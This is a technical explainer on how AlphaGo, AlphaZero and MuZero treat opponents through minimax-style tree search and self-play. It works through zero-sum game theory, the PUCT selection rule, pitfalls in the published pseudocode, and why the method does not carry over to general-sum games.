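# How AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero treat opponents, and why the method does not carry over to general-sum games

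## Zero-sum and general-sum games

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that the AI company DeepMind published between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo learned Go from human experts' games and then from games against itself, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, 2016). AlphaGo Zero started from random play, used no human games, and won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaZero uses a more general version of AlphaGo Zero's algorithm to play chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement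 Learning Algorithm*, 2017). MuZero does not need the rules because it learns its own model of what each move leads to, and it also plays single-player Atari video games (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, 2019).

All four programs choose moves by searching a tree of possible continuations, and in the board games all four train by playing against themselves. Both the search and the training assume that one player's gain is the other's equal loss. The AlphaGo paper explicitly considers only games of this kind, in which the two players' rewards satisfy r₁(s) = −r₂(s). The assumption is correct for Go and chess but not for many other games. A few definitions from game theory are enough to explain what the method misses in those games.

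### Payoffs, policies and equilibria

A payoff is the number a player receives when the game ends. AlphaZero's payoffs are −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each move in each state. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy".

The smallest interesting games have one decision per player, and their payoffs fit in a table. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin at the same time. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they don't. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

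| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. In a general-sum game they need not. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate with the other or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
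| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the cells add up to 6, 5, 5 and 2. The players' interests conflict in part (each does best by defecting against a cooperator) and agree in part (both prefer the top left cell to the bottom right). In a coordination game the interests can agree completely. This one comes from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
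| **B** | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most possible against fixed policies of the other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each of which is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing only their own policy. John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise.

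Matching pennies shows why the proviso matters. If either player favours one side of the coin, the other can exploit this, so in the only equilibrium both players show heads half the time. The prisoner's dilemma also has a single equilibrium, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. The coordination game has three equilibria: both players choose A, both choose B, or both toss a coin to decide. If they toss coins, they match only half the time and average −4.5 each.

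Daskalakis (2023) points out in *Topics in Multiagent Learning* that any game can be written as a huge table whose rows and columns are complete contingency plans, though this discards the game's structure. Theorems about tables therefore cover Go as well. Go differs in having perfect information, which means that every player sees the whole state and players move one at a time. Matching pennies lacks perfect information because each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. Games with perfect information always have an optimal policy that never randomises, as Schmid explains in the thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

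### The minimax theorem

In a two-player zero-sum game, one function describes both players' payoffs. Let u(x, y) be the row player's payoff when the row player uses policy x and the column player uses policy y. The column player's payoff is −u(x, y), so the column player wants to minimize u.

Now suppose the row player has to announce a policy first. The column player will answer with whatever y makes u smallest, so the best the row player can do is max over x of min over y of u(x, y). If instead the column player announces first, the row player gets min over y of max over x of u(x, y). Going second can't hurt, so the second quantity is at least as large. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two are in fact equal:

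max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = V

This is the minimax theorem, and V is the minimax value of the game. The theorem requires that players can randomise. Endriss (2024), in *Zero-Sum Games*, uses matching pennies to show that it fails otherwise. The row player gets −1 if they must name a side of the coin first and 1 if they name it second. If players can toss coins to decide, the row player's expected payoff is 0 in both cases.

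V need not be zero. In an example from Kandasamy's lecture *Two Player Zero Sum Games*, the top row gives the row player 0 in the left column and 2 in the right, and the bottom row gives 5 and 1. The row player can average 5/3 against either column by playing the top row two-thirds of the time. The column player can hold the row player to that average, whichever row is played, by choosing the left column one time in six. Neither player can guarantee a better average, so V is 5/3.

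A policy that guarantees V in the worst case is called a maximin or "safe" policy. In two-player zero-sum games, the safe policies are exactly the equilibrium policies. To prove one direction, that every equilibrium policy is safe, suppose a player in an equilibrium had another policy with a better worst case. The opponent's current play is already the worst case for the player's current policy, so the other policy would do better against it. The player would then gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is an equilibrium.

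The theorem also gives a way to measure imperfect policies. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, compared with the value of the game. If the row player in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time, the best response is to show tails always, and the row player then averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is 0.2. Definitions vary, so published figures may not be directly comparable. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) uses this definition for a single policy. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, adds up the shortfalls of both players, a sum often called NashConv, and Schmid divides that sum by the number of players. Exploitability also measures only the worst case. Schmid notes that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns.

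### Why any equilibrium will do

A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but it does not matter which one a player picks or whether the opponent has picked the same one. *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision* (2023) proves this using only the definition of a best response.

Let (x, y) and (x′, y′) be two equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≤ u(x, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y) ≤ u(x, y)

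The first inequality holds because y is the column player's best response to x, so switching to y′ cannot lower u. The second holds because x′ is the row player's best response to y′, so x cannot give a higher u against y′ than x′ does. The third holds because y′ is the column player's best response to x′, so switching to y cannot lower u. The fourth holds because x is the row player's best response to y, so x′ cannot give a higher u against y than x does.

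The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and both equilibria have the same value. The equalities also imply that the pair (x, y′) is an equilibrium. Against x, the policy y′ gives up no more than the best response y, so y′ is also a best response. Against y′, the policy x earns as much as the best response x′, so x is also a best response. The same reasoning shows that (x′, y) is an equilibrium. Nash called this property interchangeability.

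In the coordination game it fails. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are equilibria, but if the row player takes A from the first and the column player takes B from the second, each gets −10. The chain no longer holds because it relied on the column player wanting u to be small, and here the column player wants u to be large. Choosing among equilibria is then a separate problem, called equilibrium selection.

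In two-player zero-sum games, equilibria are interchangeable and all give a player the same payoff. A general-sum game can have the first property without the second. In a security game, for example, a defender spreads guards over possible targets and an attacker picks one, and one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) uses a related zero-sum game to prove that the equilibria are interchangeable, but the defender's payoff can differ from one equilibrium to another.

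A game with a single value can still have many equilibrium strategies. Kuhn poker, a tiny zero-sum poker game worth −1/18 to the first player, has a family of equilibria that differ in how often the first player bluffs. Leal ran two standard solving algorithms on it, and they reached bluffing frequencies of 0.180 and 0.068. The choice makes no difference against a best-responding opponent but does against flawed ones, though by less than 0.02 in these experiments.

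### What the structure gives a designer

A two-player zero-sum game has one well-defined value for a program to learn. With perfect information, each position is the start of a smaller game of the same kind, so it has its own minimax value, and a neural network that estimates these values has a fixed target.

An equilibrium policy also guarantees the program at least V against any opponent, even one it knows nothing about. If it plays both seats of the game equally often, it can't lose on average. It may fail to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes, but those mistakes never reduce its payoff below V.

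Players in a two-player zero-sum game also do not have to agree on an equilibrium. If two teams solved the same game separately and found different equilibria, the mismatch would not hurt either team's program when the two played each other. An equilibrium is also easier to find than in general-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) derives a polynomial-time method for two-player zero-sum games in table form, but no such method is known for general-sum games.

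Part of this still holds when payoffs no longer cancel. As Endriss shows, each player in any two-player game has a security level, the most that player can guarantee whatever the other does, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. But the opponent no longer has a reason to hold the player to that level. In the coordination game, a player who treats the partner as an enemy will toss a coin between A and B and average −4.5 whatever the partner does, even though the partner also wants to coordinate, which would give each of them 1. That average is still better than the −10 that comes from aiming at different equilibria. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that, outside zero-sum games, equilibrium play can earn a player less than the security level unless the players coordinate.

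In general-sum games, safe policies may also fail to form an equilibrium. An exercise by Endriss describes a game in which two players want to choose the same action. If they match, the row player gets 8 on either action, while the column player gets 2 on the first action and 4 on the second. If they don't match, both get nothing. The row player's safe policy is to choose each action half the time, and the column player's is to choose the first action two-thirds of the time. But a row player who knew the column player's policy would always choose the first action, so the two safe policies are not an equilibrium.

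Worst-case play can turn out well in a general-sum game, though the minimax theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct games in which two maximin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium. When both players have at least two actions and one has at least three, some of these games keep this property under any small enough change in the payoffs.

### Why "two-player" matters as much as "zero-sum"

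Payoffs that sum to zero are not enough to produce the guarantees, because any general-sum game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who has no choices and receives whatever payoff brings the total to zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dummy gets −6 when both players cooperate, −5 when only one defects and −2 when both do. The two original players still have the same options, payoffs and equilibrium as before.

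The dummy player is a common device. *Stochastic Multi-player Competitive Games in Discrete Time* (2014) uses a player 0 with no right to act, and *Conservation Law of Utility and Equilibria in Non-Zero Sum Games* (2010) uses a "passive player" with a single strategy. Adding a dummy shows that three-player zero-sum games include every difficulty of two-player general-sum games. If the coordination game gains a dummy that receives −2 for a match and 20 for a mismatch, it becomes a zero-sum game whose equilibria have different values and are not interchangeable. Endriss's matching game with a dummy also shows that safe policies do not always form an equilibrium in an n-player zero-sum game, which is a question Kandasamy sets for students.

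This matters in practice because many games for three or more players look zero-sum. In six-player poker, the chips some players win are the chips others lose. But a particular rival does not necessarily gain when the program loses, so no single opponent wants the exact opposite of what the program wants.

### Questions to ask before using AlphaZero-style search

Hoffmann's *Game Tree Search, Learning Architectures* lists the restrictions behind this kind of search: a fully observable state, deterministic moves, a finite game that always ends, and two players with opposed payoffs. Determinism matters least for the treatment of opponents, since the minimax theorem also covers games with dice, and a search can average over the rolls. The other restrictions are worth checking for each game, and chess, shogi and Go satisfy them.

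1. How many players are there? With more than two, the guarantees fail even if the payoffs always sum to zero.
2. Do the payoffs cancel at every possible ending? Any constant total will do, since subtracting a constant changes nobody's best response. Football is a useful trap, as Endriss notes. With 3 points for a win and 1 each for a draw, a decisive match hands out 3 points and a drawn one only 2. Under the older rule of 2 points for a win, the total was always 2.
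3. Is anything hidden from a player? If so, the minimax theorem still holds, but good play may have to be random, and ordinary tree search can go wrong even in very small games. Schrittwieser and colleagues say in a footnote that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker.
4. Do players ever move simultaneously? A move that the opponent cannot yet see is a form of hidden information, so chess with simultaneous moves is no longer a game of perfect information, even with every piece in plain view.

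## How the tree search chooses moves for the opponent

Half the moves in the continuations that the four programs search are the opponent's. The search chooses these moves with the same neural networks and rule that it uses for the program's own moves, after changing the sign of the values. None of the programs has a separate model of the opponent.

### One value for both players

In the AlphaGo paper, Silver and colleagues treat Go as an alternating Markov game, in which players take turns and the current state contains everything that affects what can happen next. They use the following notation:

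- s is a state, which for Go means the position and whose turn it is.
- a is an action, which here means a legal move in s.
- f(s, a) is the state that follows when a player makes move a in state s.
- r₁(s) and r₂(s) are the two players' rewards. They are zero until the game ends, and r₁(s) always equals −r₂(s).
- z is the final result from the perspective of the player whose turn it is: +1 if that player wins and −1 if that player loses.
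- v*(s) is the optimal value of s, meaning the result for the player to move if both sides play perfectly from there on.

When the game is over, v*(s) is simply z. In every other state,

v*(s) = max over a of −v*(f(s, a))

After a move it is the other player's turn, so v*(f(s, a)) measures how good the new position is for the opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, −v*(f(s, a)) measures how good the position is for the player who just moved, so that player picks the move that makes this value largest. The formula applies again at the opponent's turn, with the roles swapped, and so on until the game ends.

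This way of computing the value is called negamax. Ordinary minimax keeps every value from one player's perspective and alternates between taking the maximum and the minimum. Both methods give the same value, because the smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives.

Suppose the program can play L or R, and the opponent has two replies to each. The values below are from the program's perspective.

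| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Value to the program |
|---|---|---|
| L | L1 | +0.8 |
| L | L2 | −0.6 |
| R | R1 | +0.2 |
| R | R2 | +0.1 |

After L, the two replies are worth −0.8 and +0.6 to the opponent, who picks L2, so L is worth −0.6 to the program. After R, the replies are worth −0.2 and −0.1 to the opponent, who picks R2, so R is worth +0.1 to the program. The program should play R, even though its best outcome in the table follows L.

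Only the minus sign in the recursion represents the opponent's goal. If the players' payoffs did not sum to zero, −v* would no longer be the payoff of the player who just moved, and each state would need a separate value for each player.

A program can't carry out this recursion for a whole game of Go. Silver and colleagues estimate that a position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ sequences. AlphaGo therefore stops each line early and estimates the value of the position reached, and it mostly searches moves to which a policy network assigns high probability.

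### One simulation, step by step

The programs use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree through many simulated lines of play. The version in AlphaGo Zero is the simplest to follow. For every move a from a state s in the tree, the search stores four numbers:

- P(s, a), the prior, which is the probability that the network gives to the move before any search.
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have passed through the move.
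- W(s, a), the total value of those simulations for the player making the move.
- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), their average value.

Each simulation then has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), then does the same in the next position, until it leaves the part of the tree it has already explored. The second term is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

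   U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

   The sum counts the visits to all moves from s, and the constant c controls how much the search explores.

2. **Expansion.** The search adds the new position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.

3. **Evaluation.** The network looks at the new position once. It produces priors for the moves and an estimate v of the position's value for the player to move.

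4. **Backup.** The search goes back along the path and updates every move on it. It adds 1 to N. It adds v to W if the player who made that move is also the player to move in the new position, and −v otherwise.

This selection rule is called PUCT, which the *Alphazero Primer* for the chess engine Lc0 spells out as "Predictive Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees". To see how the bonus works, suppose c is 1.25 and a position has two moves. The first has a prior of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.3. The second has a prior of 0.4, 10 visits and an average value of 0. Their bonuses are 0.08 and 0.45, so the second move has the higher total (0.45 against 0.38) and the search tries it again. If three more visits leave its average at 0, its bonus falls to 0.36 and the first move is ahead again.

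The search applies this rule unchanged on the opponent's turns. Suppose a simulation follows L and then L2, reaching a position where it is the program's turn, and the network estimates that position's value at −0.6 for the program. The search adds +0.6 to the total for L2, because the opponent made that move, and −0.6 to the total for L, which the program made. The next time a simulation reaches the position after L, L2 looks good for the opponent. Silver and colleagues write this relation as Q(s, a) = −V(f(s, a)), where V is the search's estimate of a position's value.

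When the simulations run out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero do the same in matches, but early in their training games they pick moves at random, with probability proportional to visits. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move in training and AlphaZero runs 800. Search makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the move its network gave the highest probability.

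### How averages approach the minimax value

Q is an average, whereas negamax takes the best move at every turn, so the two values can differ a lot. If the search visits all four replies in the example equally often, L averages +0.1 and R averages +0.15. The program would still choose R, but by a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.7, and L would look like a good move. If only four in ten visits to L went to L2, L would average +0.24 and the program would play it.

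The difference shrinks because the selection rule chooses L2 more often once the search has found that L2 is good for the opponent. When nine in ten visits go to L2, the average for L is 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.46, already close to the minimax value of −0.6.

PUCT produces that nine-in-ten split quickly. The table shows the results of applying it at the opponent's turn after L, with c = 1.25, a prior of 0.5 for each reply, Q starting at 0 and each reply's value held fixed.

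| Visits to the two replies | L1 | L2 | Average value of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 4 | 96 | −0.54 |
| 1,000 | 13 | 987 | −0.58 |

The search keeps returning to L1 occasionally, because a move's bonus grows with the square root of the total visits while the move goes unvisited. But L1's share of the visits keeps falling, and the average approaches −0.6.

A formal result supports this for UCT, an older selection rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT also adds an exploration bonus to the average value, but its bonus does not depend on a network's prior. Silver and colleagues explain that MCTS makes two approximations: it estimates the value of a position under the search's own policy from a limited number of simulations, and it uses that policy in place of perfect play. With UCT, both approximations become exact as the number of simulations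 goes to infinity, and the estimate converges to v*, the position's value under perfect play.

The result holds only as the number of simulations grows without limit, so it cannot be used to judge how good a search with 800 simulations is. The search also has to keep trying every move, or it could miss the best reply forever. And the tree eventually has to reach real endings of the game, because otherwise the values would still depend on the network's estimates. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the search converges to the optimal policy when there is a single agent and to the minimax value in zero-sum games, but they do not state a limit for general-sum games. None of the four papers proves the same result for PUCT with a learned network, although the calculation above makes similar behaviour plausible.

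### Why AlphaZero averages

The tree search does not compute the minimax value directly, although chess programs had done so for decades with alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the result. Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero played in its chess match, worked this way.

In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues defend averaging by pointing out that a neural network makes errors. These errors tend to cancel when a search averages many estimates, whereas an explicit minimax carries the biggest ones to the top of the tree.

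For example, suppose the opponent has ten replies that are all truly worth 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Minimax takes the estimate that is worst for the program, which is about −0.15 on average, so it scores an equal position as bad. The mean of the ten estimates is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.03.

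This argument depends on the errors being at least partly independent. If the network misjudges a certain kind of position, and all ten replies lead to positions of that kind, every estimate is wrong in the same direction and averaging doesn't help. The average is also too optimistic when one reply really is much better than the others, as with L2, until the visits concentrate on that reply.

The match results are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also gained more from extra thinking time. But the two programs differed in how they evaluated positions as well as in how they searched. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs using MCTS were much weaker than alpha-beta programs, so averaging alone is not an advantage. Neural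 networks can also be used without averaging, as in Stockfish, which has combined alpha-beta search with a small network since 2020.

### How the four programs differ

All four programs treat the opponent in the same basic way. They differ in where the priors come from, how the search evaluates a new position and how it determines the result of a move.

| Program | Source of the priors | Evaluation of a new position | Result of a move |
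|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Network trained on human games | Value network and a fast playout | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | Network trained by self-play | Same network, predicting the winner | Rules of Go |
| AlphaZero | Network trained by self-play | Same network, predicting the expected result | Rules of the game |
| MuZero | Network trained by self-play in board games | Same network, predicting the expected result | Learned model |

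**AlphaGo** evaluates a new position with a value network and a rollout, weighted equally. In the rollout, a fast, simple policy plays both sides until the game ends. This policy chooses a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main policy network, but it matches a human expert's move only 24.2% of the time, compared with 57.0%. AlphaGo therefore simulates two kinds of opponent. Inside the tree, the opponent increasingly plays the reply that hurts the program most, while in the rollout it plays quick, roughly human-like moves without searching for the best one. Combining the value network with rollouts still worked better than using either alone, winning at least 95% of games against the other variants.

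AlphaGo's priors come from a network trained to predict human moves. DeepMind also had a stronger network, improved by self-play, which won more than 80% of games against the human-trained one when neither used search. But AlphaGo played better with the human-trained priors. Silver and colleagues write that this is "presumably" because humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. This explanation makes sense for the opponent's moves too, since a search that starts with nearly all its weight on one reply will be slow to notice a better one. For evaluating positions, however, a value network derived from the stronger policy did better than one derived from the human-trained policy.

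**AlphaGo Zero** drops the rollouts and uses one network for both priors and values. The network's input represents the board from the perspective of the player to move. Eight input layers show that player's stones in the current and recent positions, and another eight show the other player's stones. The two sets swap places when the turn passes, so the program evaluates a position for the opponent by running its own network as if it were playing the other colour. A final input layer gives the colour of the player to move, because White receives extra points for moving second.

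AlphaGo Zero estimates the probability of winning, which is enough when every game has a winner. Many chess games end in a draw, so AlphaZero estimates the expected result instead. A draw scores halfway between a win and a loss, so the search values a certain draw the same as an even chance of winning or losing, for both players. A real player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would prefer the even chance. The search can still change the sign of a position's value to get its value for the opponent, because a draw is worth 0 to both players.

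MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model. One part of the network turns the current position into a hidden state (a list of numbers with no fixed meaning), and another predicts the next hidden state after each move. The search uses the real rules only at the top of the tree, to remove illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, the simulated opponent can make illegal moves, although Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

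MuZero's search can continue past the end of the game. It always uses the network's value estimate, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same value after the game is over. Even with unlimited simulations, MuZero would therefore find the minimax value of the game as its model represents it, which may differ from that of the real game. In practice, the model was good enough for MuZero to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and to do slightly better in Go.

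### The missing minus sign

The backup formulas in the MuZero and AlphaGo Zero papers leave out the change of sign between players' turns, which is a problem for anyone implementing the searches from the papers. The MuZero formula adds the rewards along the path to the value at its end, and includes the total in the average for each move without ever changing its sign. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives its update as W(s, a) + v, without saying that v has to change sign at alternate turns.

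Taken literally, such a backup would treat the opponent as if it were helping the program. In the example, the simulated opponent would answer L with L1, because that reply has the highest value for the program. The search would value L at +0.8 and R at +0.2, so the program would play L, and the real opponent would reply with L2.

The pseudocode that DeepMind released for MuZero, copied in ipsec's *MuZero pseudocode*, handles this correctly. Each position in the tree has a label, `to_play`, that records whose turn it is. During the backup, the code adds the value if this label matches the player to move at the end of the path and subtracts it otherwise. davidADSP (2019) posted a shorter extract with the same rule.

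The AlphaZero pseudocode copied by erenon (2018), in *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, does this with values that run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, so it adds either the value or 1 minus the value. The assumption is the same, except that the two players' results always add up to 1 instead of 0.

Both pieces of pseudocode have a second problem. The backup stores each position's value from the perspective of the player to move there. But when the search chooses a move, it looks up the value of the resulting position, where the other player is to move, without changing the sign. Read literally, the pseudocode makes each player prefer moves that are good for the other. The game-specific functions are empty placeholders, and in AlphaZero's case a suitable convention for the final result could fix the mismatch. In MuZero's, the function that computes the training targets receives the player to move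 but never uses it. An implementer therefore has to choose one perspective and apply it everywhere. A test on a tiny game like the one above, where the right answer is R, will catch most mistakes.

MuZero's code adds each reward to the value it is passing up the tree without checking which player earned it. This causes no errors in Go, chess and shogi, because Schrittwieser and colleagues assume that these games have no rewards before the end. In a two-player game with points for each capture, the code would credit some of the opponent's points to the program.

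#### Why Atari needs no opponent

MuZero uses almost the same search for Atari games, but only one player makes decisions in them. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man chase the player, but they are part of the game's software. MuZero learns to predict what tends to happen after each joystick movement, including how the ghosts move, so the search does not need to choose moves for them or assign them goals.

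In the code, this means that `to_play` is the same at every position, so the value never changes sign and the search looks for the highest score at every step. A comment in DeepMind's code for a later version, which Mononofu (2022) posted as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, explains that the two players alternate in backgammon, while in the single-player puzzle 2048 it is always the same player's turn. The later version also handles chance events such as dice rolls, where the search draws an outcome at random from the predicted probabilities instead of choosing the one that is best or worst for a player.

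The search can treat something outside the program's control either as an adversary that picks the worst outcome for the program or as part of an environment that behaves predictably. The board-game programs always treat the other player as an adversary.

### What the search assumes about the opponent

**The opponent has the opposite aim.** The sign change builds in this assumption, so more search cannot correct it. Suppose L1 were the best reply for both the opponent and the program. A sensible opponent would choose it, but the search would still predict L2 and rate L poorly. More simulations would only reinforce the error, because they would move the average closer to −0.6.

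The search assumes that the opponent sees the whole state, which is correct for Go but not for poker. It also considers the opponent's moves in the order that the program's own network suggests. Suppose the network gives a reply a prior probability of only 0.1%, while the opponent's usual reply has an average value of 0.3 to the opponent. With c fixed at 1.25 and Q starting at 0, the search would first try the unlikely reply after about 60,000 visits to that position. A shorter search would miss the reply completely, even if it were very strong. During training, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the priors so that it tries unusual moves, but only at the top of the tree, where the program is choosing its own move.

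A real opponent may also know less than the program. If the opponent would find L2 only one time in four, L would be worth 0.45 on average, which is more than R can ever give. The search still recommends R because it looks for a move that holds up against the best reply. The line of play it predicts is therefore not a forecast of what a particular person will do. "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" gives an example from an informal game between AlphaGo and Fan Hui. Fan Hui did not play the reply AlphaGo predicted, but said in his commentary after the game that he preferred it to his own.

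**The simulated opponent evaluates positions as the program does.** The search uses the same network estimates for both players, with the sign reversed for the opponent. Suppose the network estimates a position at +0.5 for the program when its true value is −0.5. A better-informed opponent would steer the game there, but the simulated opponent avoids the position because its estimated value for the opponent is −0.5. The search can correct the error if it looks far enough ahead. Until then, it is least likely to find strong opponent moves that lead to positions the network overrates for the program.

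## How self-play supplies the opponent during training

The search uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate values for both players, and the network learns to do this from games. In self-play, the opponent in those games is the program itself or an earlier version of it. The choice of version matters because the network trains only against that opponent's replies.

### Which version plays the other side

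AlphaGo's self-play starts from a copy of the network trained on human games. The copy plays against opponents drawn at random from a pool of its own earlier versions. Silver and colleagues randomised the opponents to stabilise training, because a network that only faces the current policy can overfit to it. DeepMind added the current version to the pool every 500 iterations and ran 10,000 iterations of 128 games each, so the pool grew to about 20 versions. Neither side uses search in these games. Training makes the network's moves more likely in games it won and less likely in games it lost.

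AlphaGo's value network learned from a separate set of games, in which the improved network played itself. It therefore predicts how a game will end if the improved network plays both sides. Silver and colleagues would have preferred to use v*, the result under perfect play, but used this prediction as an approximation.

In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far plays both sides of each training game and searches before every move. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them. Silver and colleagues use this test to keep the training games at the best available quality, and they set the threshold at 55% to avoid promoting a network on noise alone. A network exactly as strong as the current best would pass only about 2% of the time.

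AlphaZero drops the test and always uses its latest network to play both sides. Silver and colleagues present this as a simplification, since training no longer has to wait for an iteration to finish. But it brings back the risk of overfitting, which AlphaGo's pool was meant to reduce. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists overfitting as a possible result of training against the current version.

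Older games add some variety to the training data, because AlphaGo Zero trains on positions from its last 500,000 games, or about 20 iterations of 25,000 games each. But the same version plays both sides of each game, so self-play never tests a new network against much older ones.

### The training loop and its loss

AlphaGo Zero's training is an approximate form of policy iteration, a classic algorithm with two alternating steps. Evaluation works out how well the current policy does from each state, and improvement uses those values to find better moves. The program carries out both steps with search and self-play:

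1. In each position, the search starts from the network's move probabilities p and produces new probabilities π, based on how often it visited each move. These usually favour much stronger moves, so π is the improved policy.
2. The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The result z is a sample of how well the improved policy does.
3. Training moves the network's probabilities p towards π and its value estimate v towards z. The next games use the updated network.

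AlphaZero uses the same loop. Its loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate, v. If v is 0.2 and the player to move goes on to win, this term is 0.64. If the game is drawn, it is 0.04. The average squared error is smallest when v equals the mean result, so v tends towards that mean during training. If the player to move wins 70% of games from a position and loses the rest, the best estimate is 0.4.

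This term also builds the zero-sum assumption into the training, because each game has a single result and only the sign of z depends on whose turn it is.

The second term is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, which is smallest when the two agree. If the search gives two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the network gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the term is 0.55. It would fall to 0.33 if the network matched the search.

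In the third term, θ is the network's weights and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This term discourages large weights, which helps prevent overfitting. The constant c is small (0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero) and is unrelated to the exploration constant in the search.

The network learns to imitate its own search and to predict the average result of its own games. The loss does not include the minimax value, so training can reach minimax play only if repeated improvement leads there. In practice, the search keeps improving on the network. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Ms. Pac-Man clearly better with search than without it throughout training. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man.

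### Why a policy that cannot improve is optimal

Let μ be a policy that plays both sides, and let v_μ(s) be its exact value, meaning the average result for the player to move if both players follow μ from state s. Until the game ends, this value is an average over the moves that μ might choose:

v_μ(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) · (−v_μ(f(s, a)))

Now suppose that no move in any state improves on this value, so that −v_μ(f(s, a)) ≤ v_μ(s) for every state s and every legal move a. Then even the best move is worth at most v_μ(s). It is also worth at least v_μ(s), because an average can't be higher than its largest term. So the two are equal:

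v_μ(s) = max over a of −v_μ(f(s, a))

This is the negamax recursion that defines v*. In a final position, v_μ and v* both equal the result of the game. The recursion then gives them the same value in any position where every move ends the game, and the same reasoning applies to positions one move earlier. If the game always ends, this reasoning eventually reaches the first move, so v_μ equals v* everywhere. The policy μ therefore plays only optimal moves and guarantees the minimax value against any opponent, even though it has only played itself.

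In the earlier example with moves L and R, suppose μ plays L and answers it with L1, which is worth −0.8 to the opponent. L2 would give the opponent +0.6, so μ can still improve. Once μ answers L with L2, L is worth −0.6 to the program and R is better. If μ then switches to R and also answers R with R2, it can't improve further, and its value is the minimax value of +0.1.

If the values are exact, the self-play loop is certain to reach optimal play. The first round of improvement corrects every position one move from the end, the second corrects every position two moves from the end, and later rounds never undo these corrections. AlphaGo Zero stops a game of Go after 722 moves, so 722 exact rounds would be enough to solve the game under the rules it uses.

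### What the argument assumes

An exact round would have to update every position and compare all of its moves. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes this as impossible for large games. AlphaZero instead uses estimated values and learns only from positions that occur in its games.

Both shortcuts can stop the loop too early. Suppose a move is worth 0.5, but the network estimates it at −0.3 and gives it a tiny prior. If the search never looks far enough to correct the estimate, the program will never play the move, no game will show that the estimate is wrong, and training will settle on a policy that could still improve.

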